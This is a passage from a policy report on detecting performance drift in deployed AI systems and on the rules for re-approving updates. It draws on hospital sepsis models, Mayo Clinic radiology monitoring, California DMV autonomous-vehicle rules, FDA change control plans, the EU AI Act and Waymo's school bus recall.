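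Suppose, with invented figures, that a false alarm costs $2,000 to investigate, that real drift begins once in every 50,000 cases, and that each case after that causes $100 of expected harm. Then 4 is the whole-number threshold with the lowest total cost. A team that counted only a tenth of the harm would choose 6, which lets drift continue for about 750 cases instead of 500.

The engineers should propose the threshold, because they know how noisy the signal is. The final choice belongs to someone who is responsible for the people at risk, such as a hospital's patient safety committee or, on public roads, a regulator. Kalidoss's *When AI Meets GxP*, an article on software validation in the drug industry, recommends fixing thresholds, review dates and escalation steps before the system goes live. The timing matters because a team facing an inconvenient alarm will be tempted to decide that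 the threshold was too low.

### What hospitals have found

In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, the University of Michigan switched off alerts from its hospitals' sepsis model because nurses said there were too many. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later counted the alerts at Michigan and three other health systems. The share of patients who triggered an alert on a given day rose from 9% three weeks before each health system's first COVID-19 case to 21% three weeks after it. Total alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363 a day, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients.

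A control chart could have prompted the question earlier. In the eight weeks before the first case, about 9.0% of patients triggered alerts, which puts the chart's upper limit near 10%. The share reached 10.6% in the second week of the outbreak. This calculation pools 24 hospitals, and a chart for one hospital would have been noisier. The chart also couldn't have shown whether the extra alerts were wrong. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker. Wong and colleagues didn't measure the program's accuracy.

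Kopanitsa's four systems provide better evidence on accuracy, because nobody changed the models or their alert thresholds during the study. Kopanitsa tracked discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is the ability to rank patients by risk. It is usually measured by the AUROC, which is the chance that a patient who has the outcome receives a higher score than one who doesn't. Random guessing would score 0.5. Calibration is how closely the predicted risks match the actual rates. A calibration slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme.

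For the program that predicted transfers to intensive care, the AUROC barely moved in the first six months, from 0.82 to 0.81, while the slope fell from 1.01 to 0.88. Later the AUROC fell to 0.78 and the slope to 0.71. An imaging program's AUROC fell more, from 0.86 to 0.79, but its slope fell less. A hospital that watched only one of these measures could have missed much of the decline in one program or the other.

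Missing and late data were the most useful warning signs. In the intensive care program, a rise of one standard deviation in missing inputs went with a fall of 0.42 standard deviations in the calibration slope. The figure for changes in patient demographics was only 0.05. Staff overrides were also a weak signal. Their figures were 0.07 and 0.06 in the two programs that logged them, too small to distinguish from chance, so a chart of overrides is easy to build but may miss the problem. These are associations in four anonymous systems at one organisation, and missing data sometimes rose alongside the decline rather than before it.

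Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, tested a monitor that looks for drift without needing to know patients' outcomes. They used the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals and a model that predicted death within two weeks. The monitor compared the model's outputs for recent patients with its outputs for earlier ones. It found no significant shift when it pooled the whole pandemic period, but with a rolling 14-day window it found a significant shift in April 2020, during the first wave.

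The monitor also separated some harmful changes from harmless ones. Two hospitals upgraded a common heart test without causing a detectable shift. At another hospital, a change in how often doctors ordered two blood tests caused a detectable shift, and the model's AUROC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12. But Subasri and colleagues replayed old records and chose the periods to examine partly because they knew what had happened. A live monitor would have had to detect the same changes among many false leads.

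*State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes the Mayo Clinic's live monitoring of 17 radiology programs that together run more than 10,000 times a week. One of the most useful signals was how often each program ran. The weekly count for a program that maps nerve pathways in the brain dropped to zero because somebody had changed the text label on a type of scan, and the routing software no longer recognised it. A test of the program's accuracy would have missed the problem because the program still worked.

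A program that Mayo Clinic uses to outline arteries in the head and neck began to fail more often in 2024. Each failure looked different until the annual review compared them and found that most came from new CT scanners, which produced larger images and thinner slices. When the program failed, specialists took a median of 44 minutes to do work that otherwise took 19. Mayo stopped sending it images larger than 512 × 512 pixels or slices thinner than 0.5 mm, in effect narrowing its operating limits.

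Mayo's charts also produced a misleading alarm. The number of times people accepted or rejected one program's results suddenly jumped because a new user was clicking on the wrong program's output. Mayo improved its training materials in response. Cook and colleagues don't report how many alarms were false or compare Mayo with hospitals that don't monitor, so their account shows what monitoring can find but not how much harm it prevents.

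*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment* cites a national sample in which 58.1% of US hospitals monitored their AI after introducing it in 2024, and most of those did not check continuously for drift. Good results at other hospitals are a poor substitute for local monitoring. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested the second version of the sepsis program on 227,091 hospital stays and found AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92, with large differences between institutions.

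### California's reports

Regulators can also use mandatory reports to detect drift, if they require reports of the right events. From 2014 California required companies testing autonomous cars to report disengagements, occasions when a safety driver took over because of a technical failure or some other concern. People used the numbers to rank companies, although California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) says the reports were not designed for that comparison.

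The DMV dropped the requirement in April 2026. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that drivers often took over for routine or precautionary reasons, so the count said little about safety. A company that told its test drivers to be cautious would have looked worse than one that told them to wait. The new reports vary with the permit, according to California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026):

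| Permit | Reports, besides crashes and miles driven | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | System failures and hard braking | Monthly |
| Testing without a driver | Immobilisations and hard braking | Monthly |
| Deployment | Immobilisations for driverless cars; system failures for cars with a human ready to take over | Quarterly |

An immobilisation occurs when a car stops in a traffic lane and can't continue until someone retrieves or drives it. Before the new rules, the DMV learned of these stops only from social media and the news, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Companies must now report how long the car was stuck, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle and whether several of their cars stopped at once. Simultaneous stops could point to a shared cause, such as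 a power outage.

Hard braking means slowing at more than 5 metres per second squared, about half the acceleration of gravity, for at least half a second. The car must also lose at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph) on a road with a limit of 35 mph or more. The DMV narrowed an earlier proposal to this definition because it feared that companies would have to report many sensible stops and that the public would misread them. The trade-off is the same as in CUSUM, and here a public authority chose the threshold after hearing from the industry.

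The new metrics are more informative, but they leave gaps. Hard-braking reports apply only to testing, so they end when a service moves to deployment and carries the public at scale. A quarterly report can reach the DMV three months after a car stalls, soon enough to reveal a trend but too late to catch a sudden fault. Companies also decide which takeovers count as responses to a system failure. If a test driver takes the wheel because a working car is about to make a bad decision, the company might reasonably leave that takeover out.

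California's mileage reports supply information missing from the federal crash data. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reviewed 736 federal reports of crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged that only 22% were serious enough for a human driver to have reported to the police. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than human drivers* adds that the institute could calculate a meaningful crash rate only for Waymo, the one company that had volunteered its mileage. If a fleet and its crash count both double, nobody can tell without mileage whether the cars have become more dangerous.

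### Monitoring under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, as passed, requires the provider of a high-risk system to write a monitoring plan and to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life. It lets the provider choose which signals to monitor and what thresholds to set. The provider must also report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

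This flexibility is reasonable because the law covers both exam-marking software and border control, and no single measurement suits both. It also means that an authority routinely receives reports of harm but not of the hard braking, missing data or overrides that might precede it. European authorities have to ask for these early signs, whereas California's DMV receives some of them in a standard format and can compare companies.

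Regulators have strong powers to request information. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the Act as amended in July 2026. The Act gives market surveillance authorities full access to a provider's documentation and test data where they need it. They can see source code only if they need it to check compliance and other checks have fallen short. The European Commission's AI Office supervises many systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model. It receives the serious incident reports for those systems and can order a company to preserve data.

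Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced proposal for Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* lists the monitoring and incident-reporting duties as in force since 2 August 2026. But Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the delay the European Commission proposed in 2025 is now law, so the main rules for high-risk systems won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. There is no record yet of how well the European approach detects drift.

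### When every number looks normal

Silent drift is a decline that doesn't show up in any of the monitored numbers. One cause is monitoring a measure that the fault doesn't affect. If a program doubled every patient's predicted risk, far more patients would cross the alert threshold, but the AUROC would stay the same because it depends only on how patients are ranked. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* found something similar at one of two hospitals, where false alerts from three programs increased over several years while their AUROCs and the frequency of the illnesses stayed about the same.

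Averages can hide drift too. The running average failure rate for Mayo's artery program stayed below 5% for much of 2024 while the monthly rate climbed. A long average includes many good months from before the change, and a hospital-wide average includes many patients the change doesn't affect. Separate charts for each scanner would have pointed to the cause sooner, but every extra chart adds false alarms.

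Drift is hardest to notice when it causes a kind of error that nobody is counting. The Arizona Daily Star reports that when Waymo paused freeway service in Phoenix in May 2026 because of problems around construction sites, federal data showed no Waymo incidents there related to freeway construction. Waymo told CBS News that its later entries into closed lanes on a California freeway caused no injuries or collisions. A car can drive into a closed lane without crashing, stalling, braking hard or reporting a malfunction, so the error may not fit any category in California's routine reports. A police officer who sees it can issue a notice, which the company must pass to the DMV within 72 hours of receiving it, or 24 hours in urgent cases.

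Operators can look for such errors without waiting for a complaint. A hospital can have doctors re-read a random sample of cases, including those the software handled with high confidence. It can also run the software on old cases with known answers to check whether the results have changed, although this won't reveal a change in the patients. A robotaxi company could compare its cars' recorded routes with the road authority's log of lane closures every night to find any wrong turn into a work zone, even if the car hit nothing and nobody called the police.

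## Which changes need fresh approval?

An operator who finds drift will usually want to fix it by changing the system, but the change can invalidate the old test results. Change control is the set of rules for which changes a company may make freely, which it must record and which need approval first.

Suppose a company retrains its model on a year of new data and changes nothing else, including the system's stated use and the kinds of input it takes. The old model made a harmful error in 5% of difficult cases. The new one does so in 3% of nine-tenths of those cases, but in 8% of the remaining tenth, which all belong to one group. That group might be construction zones for a driverless car, or patients with lung disease for a hospital program. The error rate across all difficult cases still falls, from 5% to 3.5% (0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 8%).

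California would let a driverless car company release this update without approval. The US medical regulator would probably want to review the update or a plan for it. EU law would leave most of the decision to the company.

### California's seven triggers

The California DMV's deployment rules list seven changes that a manufacturer may not deploy until the department has approved an amended application. To illustrate them, suppose a permit covers a car that needs a human ready to take over, and allows it to drive at up to 40 mph on freeways in one county, by day and not in heavy fog.

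| Change that needs an amended permit | Example | Related change that is not on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Different level of automation | Driving with no human ready to take over | Asking the human to take over less often |
| Different type of road | City streets | A new way of merging on freeways |
| Top speed more than 15 mph above the permit | 60 mph | 55 mph |
| Different area | The next county | Leaving part of the approved county |
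| Removing a listed restriction | Driving in heavy fog | Adding a restriction |
| Different vehicle make or model | A van | New driving software for the approved car |
| Different days or hours | Driving at night | More cars during the same hours |

Five of the seven changes on the list concern where, when or how fast the car drives. The other two concern the vehicle and how much of the driving it does without a human. Retraining the model for the same ODD is not on the list, so the company could release the imagined update at once. A release like the one that caused Waymo's school bus fault in 2025 would not need an amendment either.

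A good practical reason to leave routine software off the list is that the approval process could delay safety fixes. An amendment requires an updated description of the safety case and further road tests. The department then has up to 30 business days to tell the manufacturer whether the application is complete, and another 30 to send a list of corrections, so the company may wait about 12 weeks to be sure what it must correct. By then, a company that released software every month would have three newer versions ready, some of which might fix dangerous faults.

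The speed rule shows how crude a list like this can be. An increase from 40 to 55 mph doesn't trigger an amendment, even though it gives a car about 1.9 times the kinetic energy. But the rule measures increases from the speed in the approved permit, so a company can't avoid review by adding 10 mph twice.

### What still applies to a retrained car

Some of California's rules require companies to change their software. The manufacturer must certify that it will update the driving system as needed to improve safety, and to comply with any new traffic law by the date it takes effect. If Ireland's change to its speed limit sign had happened in California, the company would have had to update its cars for the sign's new meaning by that date. A privately owned car may not drive itself until it has the available updates. The manufacturer validates these updates itself.

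The department can also suspend or restrict a permit if the manufacturer doesn't report a change to the information in its application within 10 business days. That information includes a description of the safety case, so a manufacturer might have to report a retrained model that no longer fits the description. But the rule refers to the section on amendments, where the only 10-day deadline is for changes to contact details and remote staff, so a manufacturer could argue that the rule doesn't cover retraining. Even if it does, the manufacturer only has to notify the department and doesn't have to wait for an answer.

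A company also risks immediate suspension if it deploys autonomous functions that it didn't disclose in its application. A model that does the same things but makes different errors would probably not count as a new function.

The remaining duties mostly help after something has gone wrong. When the manufacturer files a federal safety defect report, it must send the department a copy the same day. The department can also ask which software version a car was running during an incident, which lets investigators trace a fault to a particular release. But the deployment rules don't require a routine list of releases, so the department may not know that a new model is on the road until it asks about an incident.

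### Approving a plan instead of each update

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) starts from a stricter rule for medical devices. A manufacturer generally needs a new marketing submission before it makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Most devices that need a submission go through the 510(k) process, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, known as the predicate. The manufacturer makes the initial decision about whether a change is significant. If it decides the change is not significant, it records the change and makes it without a new submission.

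Retraining a model can easily count as a significant change, and requiring a full submission each time would be slow. Congress therefore created the predetermined change control plan in 2022. A manufacturer describes its planned changes when it applies to sell the device, and the FDA reviews the plan and the device together. Later changes that follow the plan need no new submission. The FDA finalised its guidance for AI devices in December 2024 and issued the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025. The guidance isn't binding, but a plan becomes binding once the FDA authorises it.

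A plan begins with a description of modifications, which lists each planned change and the performance it should achieve. The FDA recommends including only a limited number of specific changes. These can include retraining on new data from the same kind of patients or adding support for a new make of scanner. The manufacturer must say how often it expects to update the device, whether people or software will carry out the updates, and whether every hospital will get the same version. The FDA is willing to consider devices that update themselves and suggests that manufacturers limit the range of automatic updates. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* points out that a plan is not blanket permission for autonomous learning or unrestricted model replacement.

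The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will make and test each change. It covers four subjects:

- **Data:** how the manufacturer will collect new data and keep the test cases separate from those used in training.
- **Retraining:** which parts of the model may change and what prompts retraining, such as observed drift or a certain amount of new data.
- **Performance:** the tests and the pass mark, including comparisons with both the original device and its latest version.
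- **Updates:** how the manufacturer will install the new version, inform users and monitor the results.

If a change fails its test and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, it must record the result and leave the device as it was. Baumhardt (2025), in *Small Change*, notes an exception in the final guidance. The manufacturer may test again if it finds that the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan, such as a fault in the test equipment that corrupted the results. This is sensible, though it gives a company that dislikes a result a reason to look for such a cause.

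The impact assessment sets out the benefits and risks of the planned changes and how the manufacturer will reduce the risks. It compares the original device with versions that each contain only one of the changes. It also covers how one change affects another and the combined effect of all of them.

Approving a plan means approving a method for producing models that don't exist yet, and the same method can produce better and worse ones. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) recommends that developers state in advance how often a training method produces a model that misses the pass mark. If one retraining in ten fails, for example, a manufacturer that retrains five times has a 41% chance of at least one failure (1 − 0.9⁵). Under the protocol, patients should not receive the failed version, but they may have to keep an older model that has already drifted. Neither the FDA's guidance nor the EU's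 AI Act explicitly calls for developers to state this failure rate.

The plan also depends on a sound way to evaluate the system's output. Some developers now use one language model to judge another's output and choose the best version. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) finds that the FDA's guidance sets no validation thresholds for these judging models, and proposes that manufacturers get an independent clinical evaluation of any change chosen this way.

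### What falls inside a plan

In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, software sounds an alarm when an intensive care patient becomes unstable. The plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as its sensitivity, the share of real emergencies it catches, stays within a fixed margin of the original's. If the original sensitivity were 90% and the margin 2 percentage points, the manufacturer would have to show that the new model catches at least 88%. If false alarms fall and sensitivity stays within the margin, the manufacturer can release the model and record the change.

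In a second version of the example, the retrained model has the same sensitivity and false alarm rate as before, but the manufacturer notices that the model can also predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer wants to advertise this ability, which requires a new submission because the plan contained no test for forecasts and doctors might act differently on a forecast than on an alarm.

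A manufacturer also departs from its plan if it changes the method. In another of the FDA's examples, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as its plan allows, but has to evaluate the results against a different reference standard from the one in the plan. Such a change will probably need a new submission even though the plan lists it. If the company releases a significant change outside its plan without authorisation, the FDA can seek a court injunction or seize the device.

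The imagined update, with its higher error rate for patients with lung disease, would therefore pass if the protocol required only a lower overall error rate, but fail if the protocol set a limit for those patients. The FDA asks manufacturers to consider which high-risk groups they need to test, and its reviewers see the proposed protocol before it takes effect. Manufacturers and reviewers have to identify the right groups without knowing where a future model will fail.

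For example, the manufacturer of Fibresolve, a lung disease program, retrained its model under a plan that the FDA had authorised with the original. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity and for specificity, which is the share of people without the disease whom a test correctly clears. The manufacturer kept each patient's data in only one of the training, tuning and test sets, and checked that the new version was not unacceptably worse than the previous one in any of the subgroups it examined.

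### Few devices have plans

Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, studied the AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of 794 (5.4%) had a predetermined change control plan, according to Eglovitch's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (2026). *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found a higher share, 28 of 168 (16.7%), in a different sample from 2024 alone.

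Dabek and colleagues also checked what the public could learn about the 43 plans:

| Element | Share of plans that reported it |
|---|---|
| List of modifications | 90% |
| Modification protocol | 83% |
| How users will hear of changes | 74% |
| Impact assessment | 72% |
| All four | 72% |

The FDA may have seen parts of the plans that the public summaries leave out, so these figures measure disclosure more than the quality of the plans. But if a summary omits the test protocol, a hospital can't tell from it what tests the next version will have to pass.

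Dabek and colleagues attribute the low uptake to "unidentified barriers". One may be the paperwork for devices already on sale. A manufacturer can use a shorter form of 510(k) to revise an existing plan but, as Baumhardt explains, not to create one. Another may be that few companies retrain their devices. *Regulating AI Adaptation* (2024) found that, of 416 AI devices, 101 reported at least one update but only six reported retraining on new data. Another 22 reported an unspecified change to the model, so more than six may have been retrained.

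### Substantial modification in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment, a check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements, before the system goes on the market. The provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a later change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that providers can avoid a new assessment by defining future changes in advance and describing them in the technical file.

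If the provider had planned to retrain its model and documented how, the imagined update would need no new assessment. Otherwise, the provider would have to decide whether an 8% error rate in one group affects compliance with the Act's requirements, which include accuracy. For most of the listed uses, providers assess their own systems, so "fresh approval" means the provider approves its own system again.

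The Act doesn't specify how detailed the description of future changes must be. A provider might write only that it will retrain the model on new data, or it might promise to retrain every quarter on data from the same hospitals and keep errors below 6% in each of several patient groups. The first description would allow almost any retrained model, while the second would rule out the imagined update. The high-risk rules don't apply yet, so authorities haven't shown which kind of description they will accept.

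EU medical device law has no directly equivalent concept. It handles changes mainly through the manufacturer's quality system and the independent bodies that assess devices, so a manufacturer may have to answer two different legal questions about the same update. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* treats the FDA's plan as the most developed model for describing changes in advance.

A deployer that makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system becomes its provider. For example, a hospital could become the provider by retraining a purchased program on its own patients' data in a way the original provider had not foreseen. It would then take over the provider's duties, including the conformity assessment. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* notes that the original provider must, where relevant, tell the new one about the system's known limitations and failure modes. A deployer can also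 become the provider by putting its own name on a high-risk system.

This rule fairly puts responsibility on whoever made the change, but it also gives a hospital a reason to leave a drifting program alone, even when the hospital has the best data for correcting it. The original provider could solve the problem by including local retraining in its own file, though it would then have to answer for versions trained on patients it may know little about. The FDA's ventilator example shows one way to do this. The plan allows different versions for different hospitals, but the manufacturer does the retraining and testing.

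### When nobody has defined the trigger

US defence buyers have a more basic problem. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, took two hypothetical programs through the planning stage of the Department of Defense's main process for buying software. One program used AI to recommend targets from images, radar and intercepted signals, with a human making the final decision. The other used conventional software to plan fuel-efficient flights. They rated the written guidance on each of five concerns as explicit, partial or absent.

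The guidance for the targeting program explicitly covered testing before release but only partly covered managing the system afterwards. It required plans for updates and long-term support. A memorandum from the White House budget office also supported contracts that provided for continued testing, a way to return to an earlier version and performance standards for new versions. But Lugo and Davis found no clear triggers for detecting drift, retraining the model or authorising it again, so officials could know that they had to monitor the system without knowing what result should make them act.

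The same guidance worked well enough for the flight planner because engineers can check a new version of conventional software against known rules and inputs. Retraining the targeting model could change its behaviour in ways those checks would miss. Lugo and Davis warn that a program office might treat a major model change as an ordinary software update and skip the necessary performance tests.

They also found no clear requirement to record which data, model and software went into each release. Without that record, an office that suspected a bad update might be unable to reconstruct the earlier version for comparison. This is even harder when an outside AI vendor changes a model without telling its customers.

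Lugo and Davis recommend that every AI program define its triggers for retraining, rollback and re-authorisation during planning. Their study is good evidence of a gap in the written guidance, but it doesn't show how often the gap causes harm. Both programs in the study were invented, one analyst assigned all the ratings, and a capable program office could write its own triggers.

### Can small changes add up to a different system?

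When a regulator approves changes in advance, a series of updates that are each small enough to pass may add up to a system very different from the one it reviewed. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* raises this concern about algorithms that keep learning after they reach the market.

The danger depends on what the company compares each update with. Let s₀ be the original system's sensitivity, sₖ the sensitivity after update k, and d the largest loss that the plan allows. If the company compares each version only with the one before it, then

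sₖ ≥ sₖ₋₁ − d, which guarantees only that sₙ ≥ s₀ − n × d after n updates.

If the original sensitivity is 90% and each update may lose up to 2 percentage points relative to the previous version, ten updates could reduce sensitivity to 70% without any of them failing. If the company instead compares every version with the original, sensitivity can't fall below 88%, ignoring measurement error, however many updates there are. The FDA's comparison with both the original and the latest version is valuable because it limits this cumulative loss.

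Comparing an update with the original version can still mislead if the world has changed. Suppose the original caught 90% of emergencies at approval but catches only 80% among today's patients. An update that catches 79% would pass because it is within 2 points of the original on the same patients. The manufacturer therefore also needs a fixed minimum, such as the original targets that the new version of Fibresolve had to meet.

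The FDA lets a manufacturer repeat only part of a device's original testing for a planned change if the manufacturer can justify the choice. This makes sense for one small update, which may have no effect on what some of the tests measure. After twenty updates, though, the manufacturer may not have repeated some of the original tests for years, and the changes may have interacted in ways that the tests of each update didn't reveal. The impact assessment is supposed to cover these combined effects, but the manufacturer writes it before the updated models exist.

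The FDA reviews the device again when the manufacturer applies for a change outside the plan. The application should summarise the updates made so far, but the FDA doesn't intend to review again whether each one was adequate. A new device must match its predicate, the existing device used as its benchmark, as it was before any changes under the predicate's plan, so a competitor can't rely on an unreviewed update. The updated version can serve as a predicate once the FDA has cleared a later submission for it.

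California has weaker protection against accumulated software changes. A deployment permit lasts until the department suspends or revokes it or the company gives it up. The company sends the department an updated safety case when it wants to expand or make another change on the list. A company that keeps entering new cities will send one often, but one that stays in its present area could replace its whole driving model, one release at a time, without sending another.

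Freezing a system after approval also has risks. The models in Kopanitsa's study made worse predictions as the hospitals around them changed, even though nobody had changed the models. *AEGIS*, which proposes a system for monitoring medical AI, notes that the FDA's database of adverse events doesn't capture this kind of gradual decline because it isn't a reportable event. A rule that made every update slow and expensive would leave more patients with old models whose evidence no longer applied.

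A system can also change completely and still have good evidence behind it. If a company replaced every part of its model and then repeated all the original tests on current data, the public would have better evidence than it had for the old version. The accumulation objection is therefore strongest where companies test each change narrowly and never repeat the full set of tests.

Advance approval is the better approach for routine retraining, as long as the plan includes a fixed minimum, a comparison with the original and separate limits for the groups most at risk. The plan should also require the full set of tests after a certain time or number of updates, even if every update has passed. California could apply the same idea by asking each permit holder for an updated safety case once a year. Companies could keep releasing urgent fixes without waiting, and the department would regularly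 see evidence about the software on the road.

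## What evidence is enough to re-validate a system?

After a developer changes a system, new evidence has to show that the change works and that the system can still do what it did before. If the world changes but the system doesn't, the evidence has to show that the system still works under the new conditions. The amount of evidence needed depends mostly on how rare the failure of concern is. A few hundred test cases will usually reveal a fault that appears once in fifty cases, but will probably miss one that appears once in ten thousand.

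### Testing a version before it acts

The cheapest method is replay, in which engineers run the new version on recorded cases and compare its answers with the known outcomes. Replay suits a program that reads X-rays, because the program's answer doesn't change the image. It suits a self-driving car less well. If the old software drove past a bus and the new software would stop, the rest of the recording still shows the view from a car that kept moving, and other drivers reacting to that car.

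Engineers can use a simulator to calculate what would happen after the car stops, and to vary the scene by putting the bus around a bend or having a child step out late. But the simulator is a model of the world and can be wrong. Some simulators learn from data how their surroundings behave, and Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment* warns that a mistake in one can spread to every system that developers train or certify with it. Suppose a simulator makes children slightly easier to see at dusk than they are. A billion simulated miles would remove nearly all the chance error from the result but would not correct this mistake. Engineers can look for such mistakes by recreating real drives in the simulator and comparing the results. The article also asks whether anyone has independently tested that simulated results carry over to real conditions.

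In shadow running, the new version receives live inputs and records what it would do, while the old version keeps control. This tests the new version on current conditions without putting anyone at risk. It has the same weakness as replay, because events follow the old version's decisions whenever the two versions' decisions differ. Shadow running also can't show how a human colleague would answer the new version's questions, because those questions are never sent.

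### Testing a version in service

In a staged release, the new version takes control in a few cars or hospitals first, so the developer can see real consequences and stop the rollout before a fault reaches everyone. But a small group encounters few rare events. If a fault causes an average of two violations a week across a whole fleet, and the new version doesn't fix it, a tenth of the fleet still has an 82% chance of going a week without a violation.

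In supervised operation, a person beside the system can step in. Stepping in prevents some harm but also limits the evidence, because nobody learns what the system would have done next. The supervisor may also help in ways that no log records, such as moving a chair out of a robot's path, and that help ends when the supervisor leaves.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose harmful events occur independently at a rate of r per mile. The chance of driving N miles without one is

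P(0 events) = e^(−rN).

If the event rate r is 3/N per mile, the chance of going N miles without an event is e⁻³, or about 5%, and at any higher rate the chance is even smaller. Statisticians therefore call 3/N the 95% upper bound on the rate after N miles without an event.

The table applies this bound to the minimum test miles the California DMV requires to issue or amend a deployment permit, assuming no harmful event occurred during those miles.

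| Application | Minimum test miles | Upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|---|
| Amendment, light vehicle | 25,000 | One per 8,300 miles |
| First permit, light vehicle | 50,000 | One per 16,700 miles |
| Amendment, heavy truck | 250,000 | One per 83,000 miles |
| First permit, heavy truck | 1,000,000 | One per 333,000 miles |

These are weak guarantees for a large fleet. In October 2025, Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, according to NHTSA. At one event per 8,300 miles, a fleet that size would have about 240 events a week. Human drivers in Phoenix have about one crash with a serious injury or death per ten million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars have a lower rate, a company would need 30 million miles without such a crash, which is 1,200 times the minimum for a light-vehicle amendment.

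The road test is better at finding frequent faults. A fault that appears once per 1,000 miles should turn up about 25 times in 25,000 miles. The updated safety case can also draw on simulation, so the road test is a check on the case rather than its only evidence. Old evidence still counts if the change is narrow. A company that adds one neighbourhood to its service area doesn't need to prove again that its cars stop at red lights.

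But the test may include few school buses. If a car meets a stopped one once per 1,000 miles, it will meet about 25 during the test. A car that wrongly drove past one in ten would still have a 7% chance (0.9²⁵) of making no mistakes. For a fault like this, the test should specify a number of buses instead of miles.

### A robot's 400 hours

The same arithmetic applies to supervised hours. In *ARC*, Eide and Holt (2026) propose a scheme for deciding when a robot should get more autonomy. Each permission covers one robot, one kind of task and one site. In their main example, a robot delivers meals in a care home. To gain more autonomy, it must complete at least 400 supervised hours with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours. It must also follow its fallback procedure correctly at least 98% of the time and have no unresolved incident involving an injury or near miss.

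One intervention in 400 hours is exactly 0.25 per 100 hours, so the robot would pass. But a worse robot could easily have the same record by luck. If m is the expected number of interventions, the chance of seeing at most one is

P(0 or 1 events) = e^(−m) × (1 + m).

This chance falls to 5% when m is 4.74. Dividing 4.74 by 400 hours gives an upper bound of about 1.2 interventions per 100 hours, nearly five times the limit. Even with no interventions in those 400 hours, the upper bound would be 0.75 per 100 hours. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is within the limit, the robot would need 1,200 hours with no interventions or about 1,900 hours with one.

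The formula also gives the chance that robots of different quality would pass the intervention test:

| True interventions per 100 hours | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94% |
| 0.25 | 74% |
| 0.5 | 41% |
| 1 | 9% |

The test rejects most robots that need four times as much help as the limit allows, but passes two in five that need twice the limit. It also fails about a quarter of robots exactly at the limit. Repeated attempts would weaken the test further, because a robot that needs one intervention per 100 hours would have a 38% chance of passing at least once in five separate attempts.

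The 98% requirement has a similar problem. A robot would have to complete 149 fallbacks without a mistake to show with 95% confidence that it meets the standard, and a reliable robot may not need that many in 400 hours.

Eide and Holt call their figures proposals, not "empirically validated optima". They want them revised using deployment data, possibly from a Nordic research programme on robots in elder care that runs until 2029. There is a practical case for a figure like 400 hours, which is 50 eight-hour shifts. Reaching 1,900 hours would take nearly 240 shifts, and each new site would have to start again. A care home could get more evidence in the same time by pooling the hours of several identical robots at similar homes. Pooling would work only if the homes really are similar, and Eide and Holt avoid assuming this by treating each site separately.

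### The school bus remedy

Waymo's fix for its school bus fault shows how hard it can be to tell whether a remedy has worked. According to Waymo's recall report to NHTSA, the company's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September 2025. A car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on before the bus retracted its stop arm, the hinged sign used to stop traffic. In October, Waymo's engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause. On 30 October, an internal safety committee decided to release a correction without waiting for the next scheduled update.

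The correction stopped the software from prioritizing getting out of a bus's way over staying still. Waymo installed it in stages from 5 to 17 November, "following successful validation". The report doesn't describe the tests, give the pass mark or identify who judged the results.

The school district in Austin, Texas, had its own evidence because cameras on all 519 of its buses film passing cars. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that Waymo told the district on 5 November that the updates were in place. On 20 November, the district's lawyers replied that there had been five more violations and demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., when children were travelling. Some of the five cars may not yet have had the correction, since Waymo did not finish installing it until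 17 November.

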